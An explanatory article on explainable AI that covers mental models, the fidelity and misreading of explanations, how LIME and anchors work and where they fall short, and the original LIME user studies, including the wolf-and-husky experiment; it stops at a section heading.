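# Do explanations of AI systems give people accurate mental models, or mislead them?

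## What are explainable AI methods, and what is a mental model of an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops explanation methods, which are procedures for showing people why an AI system gave a particular output. Such methods existed before the term XAI. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, worked from written rules and had a component that explained its conclusions by citing them. Most current systems learn from data instead, so they have no written rules to cite. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme on this problem, and the European Union adopted the GDPR, a data protection law that many read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the present field to those two events.

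An explanation succeeds only if it leaves the reader with a correct idea of the system. Psychologists call a person's idea of how something works a mental model. People use mental models to predict what a system will do and where it will fail.

### Why people cannot read the model directly

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a neural network they trained to score applications for a higher credit card limit. The network uses six facts about each applicant, including the share of payments made on time and the number of loans. One applicant, called Alex, scored 31 and wants to know why, and what it would take to reach 50.

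Had the bank used a linear formula, Alex could look up the answer:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is a fact about Alex and each w is a weight, a number that stays the same for every applicant. If the weight on on-time payments is 0.4, one more percentage point of on-time payments adds 0.4 to the score. A neural network puts layers of intermediate values between the facts and the score. Each value in the first layer has the form

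h = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆)

where σ is a function that bends the straight line, for instance by turning every negative number into zero. The next layer does the same to the h values, and so on up to the score. One more point of on-time payments now shifts many h values at once, and the size of each shift depends on the other five facts. Anyone with access to the network can print out all its weights (its parameters), but no single weight means "late payments count against you". And this is a tiny network. Modern models have millions, billions or even trillions of parameters, as Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) note in *The Illusion of Competence*.

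Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. A model can be more opaque to some people than to others, since a developer may follow steps that mean nothing to a doctor or a loan applicant.

One approach is to use an interpretable model, such as a linear formula or a short list of rules. The model is simple enough for people to read, so it serves as its own explanation. Most XAI methods are instead post hoc, meaning that they leave the black box unchanged and run a second procedure on it afterwards. Some fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people see in its place. LIME, one of the best known, fits a surrogate around one prediction at a time.

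### What an explanation looks like

Explanations come in several forms. The table shows invented examples of what Alex might receive. The saliency map needs an image, so suppose the bank also runs a model that checks scanned payslips for forgery.

| Form | What Alex might see | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | On-time payments: −9. Number of loans: −4. Age of oldest account: +3. | A score for each part of the input: how far it pushed this output up or down |
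| Counterfactual explanation | "With 95% of payments on time and one loan fewer, the score would be 50." | A small set of changes that would lead to a different output |
| Response curve (individual conditional expectation, ICE) | A line showing Alex's score as on-time payments go from 0 to 100% | How the output moves when one fact changes and the rest stay fixed |
| Rule | "If on-time payments are below 85% and there are more than three loans, the score is below 40." | Conditions under which the model gives this output |
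| Saliency map | A heatmap over the payslip, red along the left edge | Which regions of the image influenced the output |
| Written explanation | "The score is low because several recent payments were late." | A reason in ordinary language |

The red edge on the payslip would be worth investigating, because the forgeries in the training data may all have come from one scanner that left a dark strip there. In that case, the model would have learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not outside it. Catching such faults is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

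Each of these is a local explanation, which concerns one prediction and holds at most for inputs close to the one behind that prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs, for example by ranking the six facts by their average influence over every applicant. The two can differ without either being wrong. On-time payments may decide most applications but barely change the score of someone whose record is average. One person whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed saw a global ranking after a local one and found the mismatch "very confusing".

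### What an accurate mental model is good for

The term "mental model" comes from psychology. Philip Johnson-Laird, who did much to establish it, held that understanding something means having a working model of it in one's mind. Researchers studying computer use adopted the idea. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe mental models of computer systems as partial abstractions, so users shouldn't be expected to have a complete model of the network. Researchers usually study mental models by interviewing people or asking them to draw diagrams. Mueller and colleagues point to a method that may suit AI better, from a 2001 study in which Muramatsu and Pratt gave people web search queries and asked them to predict the results and explain their predictions.

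An accurate mental model should let Alex predict roughly what score a friend with a similar record would get, and how Alex's own score would change after paying off a loan. Researchers test these abilities as forward simulation, which is predicting the output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, which is predicting it again after the input has changed. A loan officer also needs a sense of where the AI model goes wrong and which applicants it cannot assess at all. This matters here because Xuan and colleagues' network was right only 73% of the time.

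Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, express these abilities in symbols. Let f(x) be the true answer for applicant x and g(x) the model's prediction. The model's error, z(x), is 1 where f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 where they agree. The person's mental models are their approximations of these three functions, written f^H, g^H and z^H. The closer g^H is to g, the better the person understands the model.

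They conclude from this that explanations alone cannot show people where a model is wrong. Explanation methods draw their content from g, so they can bring g^H closer to g, but nothing in g shows where it differs from f. People need some knowledge of the task to find those places. If Alex's attribution showed that a large number of loans had *raised* the score, only somebody who knew something about lending would find this odd. The proof covers people without such knowledge, and few loan officers lack it. This limit matters more for unfamiliar data, where an explanation may teach people exactly how the model behaves and still leave them unable to tell when it is wrong.

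### Two links, and how each can break

The accuracy of the mental model a person forms from an explanation depends on fidelity and understanding. Fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness or correctness, is how closely the explanation matches what the AI system does. Understanding is how well the person grasps the explanation.

Explanations can lack fidelity to the model they describe. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An applicant could understand that explanation perfectly and still come away with a false belief about the model. The paper also describes explanations that change from one run to the next. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, often relies on random sampling, so two runs with different random seeds can pick out different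 features as important for the same applicant.

Afroogh and colleagues think that this link is necessarily weak. If a surrogate matched the black box completely, they argue, people could use the surrogate as the model and there would be no black box left to explain. So any useful surrogate must be unfaithful somewhere, or else its faithfulness is unknown. This argument works for a surrogate of the whole model. It is weaker against local explanations, since a simple formula can match a complicated model closely near Alex and badly elsewhere. Readers of a local explanation need to know which cases are close enough to Alex for the formula to apply.

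People can misread an explanation even when its fidelity is perfect. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them an attribution, a counterfactual and response curves for Alex. All nine correctly read from the attribution which facts had mattered most. Four of them also took it to show which way to change a fact, because they assumed that a negative contribution meant the value was too low. It can equally mean that the value is too high, as with too many loans. Seven assumed that the facts changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the shape of the response curves, which do not measure it. Seeing the three explanations side by side did not reliably help, because people tended to pick a favourite and read the others as confirming it. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because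 they hide the details of how they were made, and readers who need those details guess at them.

A follow-up study measured this with 316 participants, who answered ten questions about two new applicants and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who saw only an attribution answered 67.6% of questions correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it did not, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time, and participants shown response curves did so 16.4% of the time. The test format may explain part of the shortfall, since people expect a question to have an answer. But the interviewees, who had to talk through their reasoning, made the same mistakes.

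An explanation can misrepresent how a system works and also mislead the people who read it. Sieker and colleagues tested systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words, secretly giving them some of the pictures in black and white. Asked what season one of these photos showed, a system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass dry, though it had received no colour information. The explanation was plausible but not faithful, because these systems had learned to write explanations from examples. All 160 participants saw the pictures in colour; half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations. The explanations did not help people notice that the system was colour-blind, and made it seem more competent whether its answers were right or wrong. The systems were small even for 2024, and current ones make fewer such mistakes,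 but the finding about how readers respond is more lasting.

### Why people do not notice

People overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

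Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works, and attend to the parts they can see. But in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues found in three experiments that trying to explain a zipper also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. The attempt seems to make people humbler in general, rather than only revealing a gap in one subject.

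An AI explanation invites the same error because it is short, names familiar things, and doesn't require the reader to explain anything. Consistent with this, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people found an explanation easiest when they had a good understanding of what it stated and a poor understanding of what it left unspecified. A reader's sense of having understood is therefore weak evidence of an accurate mental model.

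### Trust, reliance and deception

Trust and reliance differ from understanding, though studies often measure one in place of another. Trust is an attitude of confidence in the system, and reliance is acting on its output. A loan officer may follow a score she distrusts because the bank requires it, and a colleague may admire the system and still decide every case himself. Neither her reliance nor his trust shows whether they could predict the system's scores. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may raise trust without changing understanding or performance.

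Overreliance means accepting an output when it is wrong. The reverse error, rejecting an output when it is right, also does harm. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives twenty SHAP values, cannot interpret them, and then ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links both errors to the illusion of explanatory depth.

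An explanation is misleading if it leaves people with a false belief about the model, whether or not anyone intended it, and deceptive if someone made it in order to mislead. Martens and colleagues also give a credit example of deception. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less. It withholds another counterfactual, that it would have approved the loan if she had been a man. Both statements are true of the model, so checking the fidelity of the one she received would reveal no problem. The explanation would be just as misleading, but not deceptive, if the software had stopped at the first counterfactual it found and nobody at the bank had known about the other.

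Researchers disagree about how useful explanations of AI systems are. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) argue in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* that explanations let people oversee AI systems, detect bias and hold organisations to account. Afroogh and colleagues reply that, after a decade, post hoc methods have mostly failed to do this for ordinary users. They grant that these methods help developers with debugging, but favour having experts test a system's outputs directly and putting more work into interpretable models. Martens and colleagues consider explanations vital, but warn that a poor one may do more harm than a prediction with no explanation.

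## How does LIME explain a prediction, and what does it leave out?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the local surrogate method mentioned above. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it for any model in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. More than 21,000 papers had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants.

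LIME relies on the idea that a curve looks straight when you zoom in far enough. It finds the simple formula that best matches the bank's network for applicants like Alex.

### Building an explanation

LIME starts by describing the input in parts that people can recognise. A sentiment model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, may turn a film review into a form, x, made of hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME describes the same review with a list, x′, that has one entry for each distinct word. An entry is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For an image, the entries stand for superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a row in a table, such as Alex's application, the software divides each column into ranges, by default four that each hold a quarter of the data. An entry is 1 when a value falls in the same range as Alex's.

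Next, LIME makes altered copies of the input. For a review, it draws a random number, deletes every occurrence of that many distinct words, and repeats this 5,000 times by default. For an image, it greys out superpixels. Each copy has a list of ones and zeros, z′, and a version that the model can read, z. LIME feeds every z to the model, f, and records the output f(z), such as the probability that the review is positive.

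Copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME gives each copy a weight through a proximity kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures distance and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has weight 1, and the weight shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows, faster when σ is small.

The surrogate, g, is a linear formula that adds up a weight for each part still present. LIME looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

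L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss is the squared difference between the model's output and the surrogate's on each copy, multiplied by that copy's proximity weight and summed over all copies.

A review with 200 distinct words would then have 200 weights, too many for anyone to read, so LIME allows at most K of them. The full objective is:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

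Here G is the family of formulas LIME can choose from, and Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, which is zero for formulas with at most K words and infinite for longer ones. The explanation, ξ(x), is the formula with the lowest total. Finding it exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and then fits the weights of those words by least squares.

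LIME shows the person a short list of words or a few highlighted patches of an image. In one of the 2016 examples, an image network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 for a picture of an acoustic guitar. The ten superpixels that LIME highlighted included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looked reasonable.

### A two-word example

Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1, and a text with neither word 0.5. Only four samples are possible, so we can work out the linear fit by hand. The table shows the fit for two choices of proximity weight.

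| Words left | Model's output | Fit with equal weights | Proximity weight | Fit with proximity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.71 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| **Weight on "not"** | | **0.30** | | **0.43** |
| **Weight on "bad"** | | **0** | | **0.13** |

If every version of the phrase is weighted equally, LIME's coefficient for "not" is the average output when the word is present, 0.6, minus the average when it is absent, 0.3. For "bad", both averages are 0.45, so its coefficient is 0. Yet deleting "bad" from the phrase halves the output, from 0.8 to 0.4. The coefficient is 0 because "bad" adds 0.4 next to "not" and subtracts 0.4 on its own, and the two effects cancel.

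A formula with one more term would match all four outputs exactly:

f = 0.5 − 0.1·not − 0.4·bad + 0.8·not·bad

The last term is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both words are present. It is the largest term in the formula, but LIME's surrogate has no interaction term. The fit spreads the effect over the weights of the separate words, so "not" gets a positive weight even though the word by itself lowers the score.

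Interactions don't always disappear like this. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) proved that when a model responds only if several particular words are all present, LIME gives each of those words a large positive weight and the other words small ones. But the weights don't show that the words must appear together. For example, an equal-weight fit gives two words 0.5 each whether the model outputs 1 only when both appear or adds 0.5 for each one.

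The last columns of the table show the kernel's effect. The sample weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to a kernel width of about 1.2 if the squared distance is the number of deleted words. "Bad" now has some importance, though the model has not changed. With a still narrower kernel, the surrogate's word weights approach 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", which are the drops in score from deleting each word alone. That surrogate fits the three nearest samples perfectly but assigns the empty text a probability of −0.3, which is impossible.

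So a wide kernel averages a word's effect over many contexts, while a narrow one measures its effect in this phrase. A user might reasonably want either, but LIME's display does not show which one they are seeing.

### How near is "near"?

Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width, and *BayLIME* (2020) also reports that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings. Most people use the default, which is wide. Under Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for the text software, a copy missing half its distinct words still has a weight of 0.50, and one missing three quarters has a weight of 0.14.

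The version for tables is looser still. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how it draws its samples: for each column it picks one of the four ranges at random, then a value within that range. A typical sample therefore matches Alex on only one or two of six facts. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns. At that width, a sample that differs from Alex on *every* fact still has 41% of the weight of one that matches on all of them. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75d), which would make it 51%.)

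Garreau and von Luxburg also worked out what the explanation becomes as the kernel gets very wide. Alex's weight for on-time payments is then 4/3 of a simple difference: the average output for samples in Alex's range of on-time payments, minus the average for all samples. That describes applicants in general more than Alex. Two applicants whose facts fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. An applicant just across the edge of a range can get a completely different explanation.

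Changing the kernel width can change the explanation. For one review, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a model that classifies wines and found that a width of 0.1 made every weight zero, while moving from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), widening the kernel makes explanations more stable from run to run but less faithful to the model, and narrowing it does the reverse.

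A wide neighbourhood can also lead LIME to credit features that played no part in the prediction. If a bank model scores homeowners by income and renters by on-time payments, a homeowner's explanation should not include on-time payments. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that LIME can make this kind of error with models built this way. This is consistent with Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that features a model *never* uses get a weight of about zero, because the wrongly credited features are ones the model uses for other people.

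Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how well surrogates match a small neural network at different distances from the explained case. The network separated two classes of points on a plane. Burger took 50 points where the network was almost undecided, fitted a surrogate around each, and compared the two models' probabilities on fresh samples. The mean squared difference was 0.109 close to the explained point and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the samples lay close, so they hardly affected the average. Undecided points are the hardest for a surrogate to match, and Burger fitted the surrogates directly, without LIME's kernel. But with any local surrogate, a good average match over the neighbourhood can hide a poor match at the point the reader asked about.

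### Limits of the parts and the samples

The 2016 paper describes two limits. First, the parts LIME uses in its explanations may not be able to capture why the model made a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because greying out one patch leaves the sepia in all the others. LIME will still return its K best patches. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, no linear formula is faithful there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the samples and showing that number to the user.

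A fidelity score would help in the "not bad" example, where the equal-weight fit misses every output by 0.2, but it doesn't catch everything. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the same cases with and without sorting numbers into ranges. The attributions changed, but a user checking only the fidelity score would have missed this, because the local R² (the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces) stayed almost constant.

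Many of the samples are also unrealistic. LIME changes each column independently, so it may run the bank's model on an applicant who has never had a loan but has a long record of late repayments. These outputs shape the explanation, although no such person will ever apply. In Burger's tests on US census records, a detector of unusual cases flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples, compared with 10.1% of real records that were new to it. Plain random noise can even produce impossible values. Most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, so symmetrical noise around zero makes each of the two negative half the time, and at least one of them negative in three samples out of four.

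### Do two runs agree?

Like SHAP, LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. The 2016 paper called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples count for less. Later work supports this only for some cases. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's weights converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and advised taking as many samples as possible. But the number their proof requires rises steeply as the kernel narrows. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a simple rule-based model and a review with 35 distinct words, the weights stayed close to the values their theory predicted.

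Results on working systems are also mixed. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each case in energy data. Explanations of fault detection were very consistent, but explanations of predicted energy use varied more when a building was near the boundary between two building types. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) similarly compares how repeated runs rank the same regions of a document image.

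Burger tested how much an explanation's top-ranked feature depends on chance and how much on the sampling method. For 250 people in the census data, one procedure built each neighbourhood from the 150 most similar real records. Drawing a second random sample from the same records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the columns, so that the values in a row no longer belonged together, changed it in up to 20%, with almost no change in fidelity. With LIME's own sampler, the top feature differed from the first procedure's in 90% of cases, and the surrogates had nearly three times the squared error on similar real people. The two samplers differed in several ways, so the 90% can't be attributed to any one difference. The shuffling result is easier to interpret, and it means that two explanations can be almost equally faithful by this measure and still give different main reasons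 for a prediction.

The sizes of the weights can also be misleading. In an experiment in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a model was equally sensitive to two features, but LIME gave one a much larger weight. The paper advises readers not to take the exact values too seriously.

### From one case to the whole model

A person deciding whether to use a model needs more than one local explanation. SP-LIME (SP means "submodular pick"), a method from the 2016 paper, therefore selects a few cases for the person to read.

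SP-LIME first explains every case in a collection and puts the results in a table, W, with a row for each case and a column for each word. W_ij is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of case i, without its plus or minus sign. Each word then gets an overall importance:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

Words that matter in many explanations score highest. The coverage of a set of cases, V, is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

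c(V) = Σ I_j, over every word j with W_ij > 0 for some case i in V

If a person is willing to read B explanations, SP-LIME looks for the B cases with the greatest coverage. It builds the set one case at a time, each time adding the case that increases coverage most. Once it has chosen a review explained by "bad" and "dull", a second review with the same two words adds nothing, so it chooses one explained by "funny" and "plot" instead. Each new case adds less as coverage grows, and for problems of this kind, choosing step by step always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

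That guarantee concerns words in explanations, and a person can see every important word and still miss how the model uses them. The table doesn't record whether a word raises or lowers the score, so "not" counts as covered after one appearance, even if it raises the score in one review and lowers it in another. Any errors in the explanations also carry over into the selection. Ribeiro and colleagues did not solve the selection step for images, where a patch in one picture has no counterpart in the next. In their experiments with people, described in the next section, cases chosen by SP-LIME were more useful than cases chosen at random.

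### Anchors: a rule with a stated reach

Within months, the same three researchers pointed out in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) that even when a local explanation is faithful, people cannot easily tell where its local region ends. They proposed replacing the weights with a rule, and *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the full method.

An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to hold the prediction in place, whatever happens to the rest of the input. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". As long as both are present, the model almost always predicts "positive". Two numbers describe such a rule, A:

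precision(A) = the share of samples satisfying A that get the same prediction as x

coverage(A) = the share of all samples that satisfy A

Among rules with a precision of at least 95%, the method looks for the one with the greatest coverage. In the two-word example, an output above 0.5 counts as positive. The rule "contains *not*" has a precision of 50%, since "not bad" is positive and "not" alone is negative. "Contains *bad*" also has a precision of 50%. The rule that requires both words has a precision of 100% and covers one sample in four. With this rule, the explanation consists entirely of the interaction between the two words, which LIME spread over two weights.

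The method starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. It estimates each candidate's precision by querying the model on samples that keep the rule's words and replace other words with similar ones. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many queries, so the method uses a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among competing options. The algorithm directs most queries to candidates that are still hard to tell apart.

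An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, which a list of weights does not. Both simulated and human users predicted a model's behaviour more precisely with anchors, as a later section describes. But anchors are often narrow. For a man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be preferable for such borderline cases. They also note that two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input, and that realistic samples are hard to produce for images. A precision of 95% on artificial samples may therefore not hold for the inputs that people meet.

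### Repairs up to 2026

Other researchers have kept LIME's weights and changed one or more of its steps. Knab and colleagues list more than 40 such variants and sort them by whether they address locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability or speed. Several draw samples that look more like real data. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from adversarial pairs, using inputs altered just enough to change the prediction of the model being explained. *OptiLIME* searches for the width that best balances stability and fidelity, and *BayLIME* adds prior knowledge to the fit so that random samples have less influence.

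Other papers replace the linear formula. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* fits curved surrogates to samples drawn close to the case, and reports lower error than LIME on every dataset and model tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree of learned decisions. These surrogates can represent interactions, but they are harder to read. In the two-word example, adding the product of "not" and "bad" makes the formula exact, but it then uses four numbers to describe four outputs, so it is no simpler than a list of the outputs.

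Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, explains cases in groups instead of fitting each one separately. It measures how much worse predictions become without each feature, groups cases for which the same features matter, and gives every case the importance scores of its group. The homeowner would then get the same explanation as the other homeowners. Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO mostly on models made of separate linear pieces, where such groups exist by construction, and they advise caution with other models.

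It is hard to say which repair works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half the variants, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME. Stability is a weak test on its own, because fixing the random seed makes LIME perfectly repeatable without making its explanations more faithful.

### What readers wrongly conclude

A feature with no weight in a LIME explanation can still affect the model's prediction, though readers will tend to think the model ignores it. In the two-word example, the feature had no weight because its effects cancelled out. More often, the feature fell outside the top K. A bank officer who sees five reasons for a refusal, none of them the applicant's sex, has no evidence that the model ignores sex.

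Readers may also assume that a weight is the amount the score would change if that part of the input changed. This is true only when the kernel is very narrow. With the sepia photographs, someone would see a few bright patches and believe that the objects in them led the model to predict "retro". Those patches would be the best explanation LIME could give, but patches can't represent a sepia tone across the whole image.

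Knab and colleagues note that if two runs disagree, the reader cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is erratic. People usually see only one run, so they have no reason to ask. Readers can misunderstand anchors in a different way. One anchor for a loan model states that a credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". The rule doesn't cover scores above 649, but a reader could easily conclude from it that 650 is safe.

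The most serious error is to read a local explanation as a global one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a sentiment model for which LIME showed "not" as a positive influence in a sentence with "not bad". Anyone who applied this to a sentence with "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to raise the score there too. The explanation was accurate for the first sentence but didn't show where it stopped being true. Even people who knew it had such a limit would find the limit hard to judge, because it depends on a distance formula they never see. A loan officer makes the same error after reading that Alex's second loan lowered the score and remembering it as a fact about second loans.

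## Do explanations help people spot a faulty model?

A faulty model can do well on the standard accuracy test. Developers usually hold back part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-back part. If a spurious correlation runs through all the data, it raises the score on both parts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that accuracy then overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. Explanations might show people that the model relies on such a correlation, and the 2016 LIME paper tested this with simulated and real users.

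### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained simple models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words LIME should find, and it recovered more than 90% of them on average.

LIME's developers then tested explanations on programs that simulated users. In one test, they labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and the simulated user had to work out from the explanations which predictions depended on those words. The simulated user did better with LIME than with the three other explanation methods for every model.

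The last simulation tested whether explanations help a user choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so it looked informative. In the test data, it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of models whose accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but differed by at least five points on the test data. The simulated user read some explanations, marked every artificial word in them, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on marked words. Over 800 runs, the user chose best with LIME explanations of cases picked by SP-LIME.

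These programs recognised every bad word on sight, so the simulations show that the explanations contained the necessary information, but people may not be able to extract it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared how well people and trained programs used explanations to look for a data fault involving missing values. With SHAP explanations, the programs reached 100% accuracy and the people 67.4%. People with LIME explanations did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's predictions.

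### Choosing between two classifiers

The first human experiment used classifiers that sort online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The posts' headers contained words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version without many of these words. They tested both on web pages about the two subjects.

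| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The web pages were split evenly between the two subjects, so the original classifier did little better than chance. Anyone judging by the first column would still have chosen it.

Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Of the four groups of 100 workers, two saw explanations from LIME and two saw explanations from a simpler method that deletes words until the prediction changes. Within each pair, one group saw random posts and the other saw posts picked for coverage. All four groups were good at choosing the better classifier, and the group that saw LIME explanations for the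 picked posts did best.

The experiment had no group that saw the posts without explanations. The better classifier also had the more sensible-looking words, so people could succeed just by choosing the list they agreed with. That strategy would favour the worse model if an odd-looking word were a reliable clue. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that tests like this can mislead researchers who ignore what people already believe.

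### Removing words from a bad classifier

In the second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations that listed ten words apiece, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted each person's words and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five new people then repeated the process on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and five more did the same for each of the 50, producing 250.

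Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three people took just under 11 minutes. Each chain removed about 200 words when SP-LIME picked the cases and 157 when they were picked at random, and the classifier improved more with SP-LIME. The workers also agreed with each other, with at least half of them choosing 174 of the 200 words and all of them choosing 68.

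This is the strongest of the three human experiments because it measured the classifier's performance on new data instead of people's opinions. But every worker had LIME explanations, so we can't tell how much LIME added. A plain list of the most common words in each class might have worked too. The workers also didn't need an accurate mental model of the classifier, only to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with God.

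### The wolf and the husky

In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent readers judged whether each answer mentioned snow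 or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students noticed the snow only in the second round. In that round, 25 of the 27 students named the snow or background and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one student did both.

The study had no control group that took a second look without explanations. Nearly half the students had spotted the pattern unaided, and others might have done so when asked the same questions again about the same ten pictures. Being asked twice also suggests to students that something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small.

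The flaw was also unusually easy to find. The researchers deliberately built a bad model that relied almost completely on snow, while a real model may use a spurious correlation only part of the time. Snow also fills whole patches of a picture, which suits LIME because it divides images into patches. People can easily recognize snow and see that it doesn't make an animal a wolf.

### The same task with control groups

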